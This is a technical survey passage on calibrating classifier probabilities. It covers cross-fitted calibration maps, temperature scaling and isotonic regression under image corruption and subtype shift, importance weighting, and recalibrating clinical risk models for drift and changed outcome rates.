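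For ordinary deep ensembles, Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested fully separate holdouts, as in k-fold cross-validation, only in experiments on when to stop training. Separate holdouts consistently did worst in those experiments, partly because they prevent stopping based on the whole ensemble's performance. The researchers did not fit temperatures on separate holdouts, so the evidence against the averaged version comes from the shared-holdout results and the argument about averaging.

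### Cross Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers calibration, which fits isotonic regression once with the new case as a negative and once as a positive, also has a k-fold form. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) describe it in *Large-Scale Probabilistic Predictors With and Without Guarantees of Validity*. For a new case, each of the K fold models produces its own pair of probabilities, p₀ and p₁. The method combines them into

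p = G(p₁) / (G(1 − p₀) + G(p₁))

where G is the geometric mean over the K folds. With a single fold this becomes the formula p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) from the ordinary version.

The ordinary version guarantees that if the calibration examples and the new case come from the same distribution, the member of the pair computed with the correct label is perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows in advance which one this is. Merging the pair into a single number loses the guarantee, and combining folds does not restore it. The geometric mean does not fix underconfidence either. If two independent models both give 0.8, with p₀ and p₁ almost equal, the combined probability is still about 0.8.

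The large average gain that Manokhin and Grønhaug reported for Venn–Abers came from a single calibration split, so it does not show how well the cross version works. They also found that Venn–Abers increased prediction time by 140 percent on average. The cross version adds to this time by running K models for every case.

### Cross-fitting only the map

Training five or six copies of a model is easy for logistic regression but impractical for a very large language model. Networks that share most of their weights take less compute to train, but a label held out from one member can still influence it through the shared weights. Fredsgaard and Schmidt observed this in BatchEnsemble, whose members share a common set of weights and differ only by small multiplying factors. With one common way of initialising these factors, the members' results on their holdouts, whether separate or overlapping,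 resembled their training results, while their test results were clearly worse. A calibration map fitted on such holdouts would be too confident, like one fitted on the training set. Initialising the factors randomly to 1 or −1 largely avoided the problem.

When retraining is impossible, a developer can still cross-validate the calibration map. Suppose the developer has a frozen model and 2,000 labelled examples it never trained on. The developer fits a temperature on 1,600 of them, tests it on the other 400, and repeats this with a different 400 each time until all 2,000 have been used for testing. If the change in Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.11, as in the earlier example, testing on all 2,000 examples instead of 1,000 from a single half-and-half split lowers the standard error from 0.0035 to about 0.0025. The developer then fits the final temperature on all 2,000 examples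 and applies it to the same frozen model, so it does not have to transfer between training runs.

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) use this idea to compare methods fairly in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. Their test-time cross-validation randomly splits the test set in half, fits the temperature on one half and measures the log loss on the other. They then swap the halves and average the results over several random splits. They argue that without fitting the temperature, a comparison of log losses can favour a method merely because its raw temperature is better. The procedure is useful on benchmarks that have no separate validation set, but it requires test labels and measures how well a correction works on data like the test set.

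### Random folds and new sources

Cross-validation with random folds shows how much the calibration map and its performance vary between samples from one source. It gives no information about a new hospital or a later year, because every fold contains the same mixture of sources. Calibration research usually has a similar limit. Silva Filho and colleagues restrict their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, except for changes in class frequencies and the costs of errors.

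Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients from each of ten hospitals, and a diagnostic model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to its prediction for every patient. The model is right for 81 percent of patients in five of the hospitals and 97 percent in the other five. In five-fold cross-validation with random folds, each fold has an accuracy of about 89 percent. A map that lowers the confidence to 0.89 therefore appears almost perfectly calibrated in every fold, although it is off by 8 percentage points in every hospital.

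The developer can detect the error by leaving out each hospital in turn, fitting the map on the other nine and testing it on the one left out. The gap is about 9 points each time. To test a map meant for later years, the developer can fit it on earlier data and test it on later data. Random folds would mix the periods and let data from after an event help calibrate predictions made before it.

Grouping matters even within a single hospital if some patients appear more than once. If one scan of a patient is in the training folds and a nearly identical one is in the held-out fold, the model may score the second as if it had trained on it. The calibration map fitted to these out-of-fold predictions then gives overconfident probabilities. All scans of a patient should therefore be in the same fold. By default, scikit-learn balances only the classes across folds, but it also accepts a list of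 splits made by patient, site or date.

Such splits can leave some folds without examples of a rare class. According to the scikit-learn guide, in the averaged version, a fold model trained without a class gives it a probability of 0, which distorts the average. If the class is missing from the held-out fold instead, the calibration map for that class has no positive examples to fit. A developer may have to combine several small sites into one fold to prevent these problems.

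The choice of folds also affects the fitted map. Out-of-fold predictions from random folds measure the model's accuracy at hospitals it has trained on, while those from folds split by hospital measure its accuracy at unfamiliar ones. The model will often do worse at unfamiliar hospitals, so a map fitted on the hospital-split predictions will usually give lower confidence. Random folds are more suitable if the model will be used only at the same ten hospitals, and folds split by hospital if it will be used elsewhere. But ten hospitals provide only ten tests of transfer, however many patients each has, and those tests are weak evidence about a new hospital unlike all ten.

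## Corrections fitted on ImageNet and used on altered images

A calibration map can also fail when the model stays the same and only its inputs change. This is convenient to study in image classification, where researchers can take photographs that a network classifies well, blur them or add artificial fog, and run the same network and map on the altered images. Any change in calibration error then comes from the images.

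### Six networks and 97 altered test sets

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Some of the networks were first trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has more than 20,000 classes.

| Network | Design | Pretraining | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | older |
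| Swin-S3-B | transformer | none | older |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | full ImageNet | older |
| BEiT-B/16 | transformer | full ImageNet, partly by filling in masked parts of images | newer |
| EVA-S/14 | transformer | full ImageNet, by filling in masked parts of images | newer |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | full ImageNet | newer |

Hekler and colleagues split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at random, fitted the calibration maps on 10 percent and tested them on the other 90 percent. They then tested the same maps on 97 other test sets. Ninety-five of these come from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to the validation images at five levels of severity. They left out the corrupted copies of their calibration images. The other two sets contain unaltered photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new images that other researchers gathered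 with ImageNet's original sampling procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

On the unaltered test images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8 percent and 0.038 for ViT. The newer networks were underconfident, whereas the older ones tended to be overconfident. ViT was also trained on the full ImageNet collection, so the extra images alone do not explain the underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues do not establish whether it comes from the architecture, the pretraining or the regularisation. Regularisation plausibly contributes, since the label-smoothed CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier also needed temperatures slightly below 1.

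Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, but barely changed Swin's. Splines and a version of isotonic regression that keeps the predicted class gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all six networks, so a single temperature was too simple a correction even for the original images.

Before any correction, the older networks' ECE rose as the corruption became more severe, while the newer networks' ECE fell, although they also made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher than on ImageNet, and the newer networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower.

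The corrections still helped the newer networks at the two mildest levels of corruption. At the two highest levels, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and every other method also raised it. Each level combines 19 corruptions of about 45,000 images, so these increases are far too large to be sampling noise. EVA was better calibrated without a correction even on ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs.

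Other networks kept more of the benefit. ConvNeXt's correction worked well on ImageNet-V2 and became harmful only on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT improved on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A. The more flexible methods lost much of their advantage as the shift grew. At the highest level of corruption, temperature scaling worked better for ViT than isotonic regression or splines.

After correction, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift and even when correction had made them worse than their own raw output. Hekler and colleagues therefore recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling. However, their ImageNet-A result suggests omitting temperature scaling if the images will be very different from the calibration set.

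### How a correction for underconfidence backfires

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 on some two-class cases and is right on 90 percent of them. The temperature fitted on these cases is about 0.63, which raises the confidence to 0.90. If altered images lower the accuracy to 78 percent while the raw confidence stays at 0.80, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 points without the correction and 12 points with it.

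The next table compares this model with the overconfident one from the earlier example, which had a confidence of 0.95, an accuracy of 81 percent and a temperature of 2. The entries are confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, assuming the shift does not affect raw confidence.

| Fall in accuracy | Underconfident model, raw | Underconfident model, T = 0.63 | Overconfident model, raw | Overconfident model, T = 2 |
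|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | +14 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | +5 | +19 | +5 |
| 12 | +2 | +12 | +26 | +12 |
| 30 | +20 | +30 | +44 | +30 |

With a correction, both models have a gap equal to the fall in accuracy, because both started with a gap of zero. Without one, the underconfident model's accuracy would have started 10 points above its confidence, so a fall in accuracy would at first have narrowed its gap. Its correction therefore makes the gap larger once accuracy has fallen by more than 5 points, half of the original underconfidence. The overconfident model has a smaller gap with its correction in every row, even though the correction becomes too small.

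Real shifts usually lower confidence as well, but the correction can still make calibration worse. If the underconfident model's accuracy and raw confidence both fall to 75 percent, it is already calibrated, and a temperature of 0.63 makes it overconfident by raising its confidence to 85 percent.

A fitted temperature below 1 is therefore a reason for caution if the images are likely to become harder. In a medical example, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, using CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The study fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82 on CheXpert, then applied them to X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system.

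The ECE changed by at most 0.006 in the four combinations of network and condition, rising in two, falling in one and staying the same in one. Confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four, for example from 0.721 to 0.764 for ResNet-50 on fluid around the lungs. A temperature below 1 raises confidence on every prediction, right or wrong, so the same would have happened on CheXpert, although Zhang and colleagues treat this rise as the main danger. The Brier scores are better evidence that the benefit did not transfer, because none of the four improved and three became slightly worse.

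Sampling error may also have contributed. The calibration set had only 202 images, so each temperature has a relative standard error of at least 10 percent. The two temperatures for collapsed lungs, 0.805 and 0.820, are at most about two standard errors below 1, so these networks may have needed almost no correction.

### Older networks and corrections that are too small

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) presented a large benchmark of accuracy and calibration on shifted data. According to Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, the benchmark showed that calibration worsens as the shift grows, regardless of the method.

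Tomani and colleagues tested post-hoc corrections systematically by fitting them on ordinary images and measuring the average ECE over many kinds and strengths of alteration. Temperature scaling lowered this average for 9 of 11 networks. For example, it fell from 0.130 to 0.049 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only from 0.202 to 0.176 for another ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The corrected networks were still overconfident, and increasingly so as the images differed more from the originals.

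The exceptions were EfficientNet-B7, whose average ECE rose from 0.092 to 0.135, and MobileNetV2, whose average rose from 0.063 to 0.143. Underconfidence on the original photographs would explain both increases. The correction can also harm older networks, so the fitted temperature is a better warning sign than the age of the architecture.

### Medical images give a different ranking

Hekler and colleagues repeated their comparison on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, 109,309 retinal scans and 5,586 chest X-rays of children. They fine-tuned ImageNet versions of ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on each dataset and fitted the corrections on the standard validation images.

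The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. The corrections also ranked differently than on ImageNet. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable, while splines and isotonic regression lost their advantage. Small calibration sets probably explain part of this, since the breast dataset has only 780 images for training, calibration and testing combined. Corrections improved calibration about as much on skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less on the other three datasets. Scarce data cannot fully explain the smaller improvements, because one of those three, the retinal dataset, is by far the largest of the four.

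Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including black corners and printed characters like those a clinic's camera might add. ECE rose together with the error rate for all four networks. ConvNeXt and BEiT had become better calibrated on corrupted ImageNet photographs, but this improvement disappeared after fine-tuning on skin lesions. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from the architecture. A developer who fine-tunes one of these networks therefore cannot assume that it will respond to shift as the ImageNet version did.

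### New subtypes and heavy cloud

A network's confidence usually falls somewhat when corruption leaves visible traces in an image. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied a change without such traces. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as dogs or vegetables, from some of their subtypes and tested them on subtypes not used in training. Their largest ImageNet task has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 new ones for testing. On the new subtypes, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0 to 60.7 percent, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4 to 82.3 percent.

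They then fitted temperature scaling and vector scaling on held-out images of the familiar subtypes. The table shows the ResNet-50 results, with ECE in percent. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 also come from ImageNet, and the iNaturalist task groups species into 25 biological orders.

| Task | New subtypes, raw | New subtypes, temperature scaling | New subtypes, vector scaling | Familiar subtypes, temperature scaling | Familiar subtypes, vector scaling |
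|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Living-17 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| iNaturalist | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on new subtypes by 18 to 57 percent. These networks were overconfident before the correction, so lowering their confidence helped. But the ECE on new subtypes was still 8 to 20 percent, while a developer who had tested only familiar subtypes would have expected about 2 percent.

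In Su and colleagues' results, vector scaling did worse than temperature scaling on new subtypes in three of the four tasks. In those three tasks it also did worse on fresh images of the familiar subtypes, and in the fourth it did better on both. Its poor results therefore seem to come from the fit itself and would have shown up in an ordinary test without any shift. Su and colleagues suggest instead that vector scaling transferred badly because it overfitted the familiar subtypes.

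To see how far a better temperature could help, Su and colleagues fitted one on labelled images of the new subtypes. The fitted temperature was between 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the familiar subtypes. It reduced the ECE on the new subtypes to between 2 and 5 percent but raised it on the familiar ones to about 10 percent. Applying the right temperature to each image would require knowing which images show a new subtype, and the networks' outputs are little help in identifying them. A low-confidence threshold that flagged 5 percent of images of familiar subtypes flagged only 6 to 16 percent of images of new ones.

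Su and colleagues also compared new subtypes with image corruption that reduced accuracy by the same amount. On average over four tasks, corruption lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 17.3 points and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9. A calibration map that works on ImageNet-C may therefore leave a network badly overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of objects.

More varied training data reduced the problem. The network was trained on 117 subtypes of dog, and its accuracy on new ones was 96.0 percent, almost the same as on familiar ones. It was trained on only three subtypes of big cat, and its accuracy fell from 96.0 percent on those to 5.3 percent on new ones. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues increased the number of training subtypes per category from one to four without adding images, and the difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points.

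A correction fitted on clear satellite images can do little for cloudy ones when the model already looks well calibrated on the clear ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on top of each of 16 frozen encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. For each of four datasets, they fitted temperatures on 400 clear images and then added artificial cloud to the test images. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent. Temperature scaling raised the mean ECE slightly, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

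The ECE on clear images was only 0.034 and 0.038 for the two groups before correction, so there was little to correct and the temperatures were probably close to 1. The 400 images contained no information about how the classifiers would behave under cloud.

### Fitting on damaged or unrelated images

If the calibration set contains no difficult images, one can add some. Tomani and colleagues add random noise to the labelled calibration images at ten levels, chosen so that the network's accuracy falls in even steps from its normal value to random guessing. They then fit the map in the usual way, using the network's outputs on the noisy images. They test it on kinds of alteration not used in the fitting, such as blur, fog and snow. The table shows the average ECE under shift for five of their ImageNet networks.

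| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling, noisy images | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| VGG-19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

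Fitting isotonic regression on noisy images reduced the ECE of every network. Fitting temperature scaling on them helped DenseNet-169 and EfficientNet-B7, made no difference to ResNet-50, and doubled VGG-19's ECE. For MobileNetV2, the noisy fit was better than the ordinary fit but still worse than no correction. At the highest noise levels the networks are guessing at random, so the calibration images may be more degraded than the average test image, which could make the fitted temperature too high.

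The two methods also perform differently on unaltered images. When temperature scaling was fitted on noisy images, the network was about as badly calibrated on ordinary photographs as it was without correction. Isotonic regression kept an ECE similar to that of the standard methods, with minor changes in accuracy. Tomani and colleagues attribute the difference to isotonic regression's greater flexibility. A single temperature has to be a compromise between clean and noisy images. Isotonic regression can lower the low scores common among noisy images and leave the high scores of clean ones almost unchanged. This would be less useful for new subtypes, where wrong predictions often have high confidence.

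Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a simpler addition on real shifts. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. The shifts included new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings in place of photographs. Their remedy adds unrelated images, in this case close-up pictures of textures, to the calibration set. It takes three steps:

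1. Collect about one unrelated image for every ten ordinary calibration images.
2. Give each unrelated image a label that spreads the probability evenly over the K classes, 1/K for each.
3. Fit the temperature on the combined set by minimising log loss.

With even labels, confident predictions on the textures increase the loss, so the fitted temperature rises. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.95 on 1,000 calibration images and is right on 900 of them. The fitted temperature is 1.34, which lowers the confidence to 0.90. Now add 100 textures on which the model also has a confidence of 0.95. Each counts as half right, so the target confidence becomes (900 + 50) / 1,100, or 86 percent, and the temperature rises to about 1.6. If a shift lowers accuracy to 80 percent without changing raw confidence, the corrected confidence is 6 points too high, compared with 10 points without the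 textures. On ordinary images, the corrected confidence matched accuracy before the textures were added and is now 4 points too low.

Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off. For networks trained from scratch, methods fitted with texture images were the best calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, but on several tasks they were clearly worse on familiar images. Using the textures mattered more than the choice of method, since a more elaborate method designed for shifted data did no better than temperature scaling once both used them. The best number of textures varied between datasets, and they settled on 10 percent after comparing results on familiar and shifted test images. A new application may need a different share, which a developer cannot determine without shifted data.

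Roschewitz and colleagues also tested changes to the training loss. Among networks without a post-hoc correction, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images. After a post-hoc correction, no training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy, so they consider such losses unnecessary if a correction follows.

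### Ensembles and pretraining

Averaging the predictions of several calibrated networks makes the result underconfident on familiar data, as the earlier example with two independent models showed. This can help under shift, because the networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, which lowers the average confidence where accuracy also falls.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this with ensembles of three networks. Under shift, fitting a temperature to each network before averaging gave a lower ECE than fitting one to the average. On familiar images, fitting one to the average did better for five of the eight tasks. This agrees with Fredsgaard and Schmidt, who advised against scaling the members individually based on work with familiar data. Using texture images for fitting often made the ensembles worse, even under shift, probably because averaging had already lowered their confidence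 and the higher temperatures lowered it further. A developer using an ensemble should therefore fit each member on ordinary images only.

Ensembles helped much less on the satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder and averaged them. For one satellite encoder, Prithvi, averaging lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the middle level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the highest. All five classifiers receive the same features, so they probably make many of the same mistakes and disagree too little for averaging to lower the confidence. The three networks in the other study could differ in both architecture and weights.

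Ensembles in general also improved calibration on familiar images, so their main drawback is the extra computing time. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images than networks trained from scratch. A comparison of networks of different sizes indicated that this came from the pretraining rather than the larger size. But pretraining on relevant images does not guarantee good calibration. On cloudy images, the encoders pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two groups also differed in architecture, size and training recipe, so the experiment does not establish that satellite pretraining was the cause.

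Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved the overconfidence with similar accuracy. On clear images, it tripled the ECE from about 0.036 to 0.108, which is a serious drawback if most images are clear.

### Weighting the calibration examples

The remedies so far prepare for shifts in general. If unlabelled images from the new setting are already available, one can adapt the correction to that setting. Importance weighting does this for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x) but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Each calibration example gets the weight

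w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

and the temperature minimises the weighted loss Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓᵢ(T), where ℓᵢ(T) is the log loss of example i. As *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* shows, the expected weighted loss in the old setting equals the expected ordinary loss in the new one. The loss in the new setting is an average over q(x) · P(y | x), and multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns this into an average over the old data with w(x) as an extra factor.

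Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images are well lit and 100 are dark, but a new camera will produce equal numbers of both. The model has a confidence of 0.95 on every image and is right on 97 percent of the well-lit images and 77 percent of the dark ones. Its accuracy on the calibration set is 95 percent, so it needs no correction there. Dividing each group's share of the new images by its share of the calibration set gives weights of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for well-lit images and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for dark ones. The weighted accuracy is 87 percent, so the weighted fit gives a temperature of 1.55 and lowers the confidence to 0.87, which matches the model's accuracy on the new mixture.

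If the old camera is still in use, its unshifted images now get a confidence that is 8 points too low. The weighted fit is also less precise, because it relies heavily on a few dark images. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 in the example, although the calibration set has 1,000 images.

The method assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, which rules out new labelling rules and usually a change in how common the outcome is. It also assumes that every kind of input in the new setting occurs in the calibration data, since otherwise p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. This second assumption fails for most of the shifts in this section. If all 400 satellite images in a calibration set are clear, no weights can make them represent a landscape under thick cloud. Su and colleagues make the same point about new subtypes, which have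 almost no similar examples in the calibration set.

Even when the assumptions hold, one has to estimate the weights. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses a logistic regression that predicts whether an input comes from the old or the new setting. With equal numbers of inputs from both, the weight is the predicted probability of "new" divided by that of "old". A small error in the probability of "new" can change the weight a lot, since 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and 0.99 gives 99. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) therefore also applies temperature scaling to the classifier that distinguishes old from new inputs before computing the weights.

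For images, the raw pixels often differ so much between two settings that the weights become extreme. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* instead compares features from inside the network, after training the network to produce similar features in both settings. In one test, a classifier trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset was right on only 70 percent of the digits in another dataset, USPS. Weighted temperature scaling calibrated it almost as well as using labelled USPS digits would have. But making the features similar can also remove information about what makes the new images harder. If images with the same features then have different chances of being classified correctly in the two settings, the weights no longer give the correct temperature.

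When no images from the new setting are available, a developer can fit one temperature on labelled data from several related settings, weighted equally. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses this as its baseline. A more varied calibration set is more likely to contain images similar to the new ones. But the resulting temperature is a compromise between the settings, so it will usually suit the original setting less well than a temperature fitted on the original data alone.

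## Risk models moved to another hospital or a later year

A hospital usually learns, days or months later, whether a predicted event happened. It can therefore use its own patients' outcomes to check and correct the model, instead of relying on the label-free remedies for shifted images. Medical statisticians expect to adjust a risk model for each new place and to check it again in later years.

A clinical risk model estimates the probability of an event, such as death within a year of an operation, from a patient's age, test results and other features. Medical papers call these features predictors. Many of these models are logistic regressions with published coefficients, so a hospital can adopt one without seeing the original data.

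### New intercept, new slope or full refit

Let L be the model's logit for a patient, the log-odds of the predicted risk. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. One way to express it is the constant a that best fits the new patients in

logit P(Y = 1) = a + L

A negative a means that the predicted risks are too high overall. The calibration slope is the number b in

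logit P(Y = 1) = a + b·L

The ideal values are a = 0 and b = 1. If the slope b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are too close to the average. *Perioperative risk scores* illustrates a slope below 1 with a model that predicts a risk near 100 percent for a group in which 75 percent have the event, and near 0 percent for one in which 25 percent do.

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, arrange the usual updates by how much they change:

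| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to fit | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration in the large | a + L | 1 | risks too high or too low overall |
| Recalibration | a + b·L | 2 | also risks too extreme or too moderate |
| Model revision | a new intercept and a new coefficient for every predictor | all of them | also predictors whose effect has changed |

Recalibration is Platt scaling applied to the model's logit, and the slope b corresponds to 1/T in temperature scaling. A new intercept or a positive new slope does not change the ranking of patients by predicted risk. It therefore does not change the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Model revision retrains the model, so it goes further than post-hoc calibration.

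A good AUC does not guarantee good values of a or b. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a random forest that predicts whether a thyroid cancer will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. At an outside hospital its AUC was close to 0.90, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 predicted, and the slope was 0.304. Predicted risks of 10 and 90 percent correspond to odds that differ by a factor of 81, but with a slope of 0.304 the patients' actual odds differ by a factor of about 4. A new intercept would correct the average risk at this hospital but leave the predicted risks far too spread out.

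### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

Calibration drift is the gradual loss of calibration as patients and care change. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, measured it in models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. They used common regression and machine learning methods to develop seven models on 2003 admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals across the United States, then tested each model on the following nine years.

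All seven models ranked patients about equally well over the years, but all came to overestimate the risk of kidney injury. This overestimation grew for the regression models and stayed small and stable for the machine learning models. The random forest and the neural network also remained calibrated over ranges of risk that covered more of the admissions.

Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to changes in the rate of kidney injury. A new intercept can largely correct this overprediction. The differences between methods appeared when the associations between predictors and kidney injury changed. A new intercept cannot correct a predictor whose effect has changed, because it shifts every patient's log-odds equally.

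Davis (2017), in the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, added models of death within 30 days of admission. Random forests and neural networks were again less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. One possible reason is that a regression with too simple a form gives the same score to patients with different true risks, so the event rate at that score depends on the mix. But a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients has an equally simple form and drifted about as little as the random forest, so the flexibility of random forests and neural networks cannot fully explain the result.

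Machine learning does not always have the advantage, either. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a hospital readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Neither result justifies leaving a model unchecked because of the method used to build it.

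Better care can also make a model outdated. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, which soon overstated the risk because outcomes improved quickly. The same article cites Luijken and colleagues, who found nine real cases in which a new way of measuring a predictor caused miscalibration, which can happen even when the patients haven't changed.

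*Validation is not enough* examined clinical AI systems already in use and found that calibration worsened earlier and more than AUC. The decline correlated more closely with missing inputs, late data and changes in the available features than with changes in demographics or outcome rates. Davis and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong link with the outcome rate. Both findings are correlations in particular hospital systems, and a hospital can easily monitor both kinds of signal. Monitoring only the AUC would have missed most of the problem in either study. Davis and colleagues also advise against relying on fixed annual or biannual updates, because drift can speed up between them.

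### Calculating the intercept from the outcome rate

If only the proportion of patients with the disease has changed, one can calculate the new intercept without fitting anything. This situation is called label shift. The distribution of features is the same as before among patients with the disease, and also among those without it.

Let π be the outcome rate where the model was calibrated and π′ the rate in the new place. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a patient with features x are

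P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [p(x | Y = 1) / p(x | Y = 0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

Label shift leaves the first factor unchanged and replaces π with π′ in the second. Taking logarithms and subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

logit p′(x) = logit p(x) + logit π′ − logit π

Suppose the rate falls from 10 to 2 percent. The logits of the two rates are −2.20 and −3.89, so the correction is −1.69. A calibrated risk of 30 percent has a logit of −0.85, which becomes −2.54, or about 7 percent.

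Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 10,000 patients at the old hospital, 1,000 have the disease and 9,000 do not. Suppose 100 of them have a predicted risk of 30 percent, and 30 of those 100 have the disease. The new hospital has 200 patients with the disease and 9,800 without. If the same share of each group gets a prediction of 30 percent there, 6 patients with the disease and about 76 without it will get that prediction, so only about 7 percent of them have the disease.

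Dividing every risk by five would not work:

| Risk at a 10 percent outcome rate | Risk at a 2 percent outcome rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 80% | 42.4% |
| 95% | 77.7% |

The argument also holds with the model's score in place of x, so the correction works for any type of model that was calibrated in the original setting. The correction requires only the new outcome rate, which a hospital may know from a registry even if it has never run the model.

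The correction fails when a difference in the patients themselves changes the outcome rate. Suppose a hospital has more deaths because its patients are older, which is covariate shift rather than label shift. A model that includes age already gives these patients higher risks, so adding the difference in log-odds counts their age twice. The correction also fails if the new hospital defines the disease or measures the predictors differently.

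Vergouwe and colleagues updated three real models on which the formula can be checked. The first predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning slow-growing and harmless. It was developed on patients treated in clinics and then applied to men whose cancer was found by screening. The second predicts death within six months of a brain injury. It was developed on patients in clinical trials and applied to patients in a European survey. The third predicts serious bacterial infection in children with fever and was applied to more recent patients at the same hospital.

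| Model | Old and new outcome rate | Intercept from the formula | Intercept fitted to the new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indolent prostate cancer | 20% and 49% | +1.37 | +2.58 |
| Death after brain injury | 24% and 34% | about +0.5 | −0.01 |
| Infection in children with fever | 13% and 11% | −0.16 | −0.18 |

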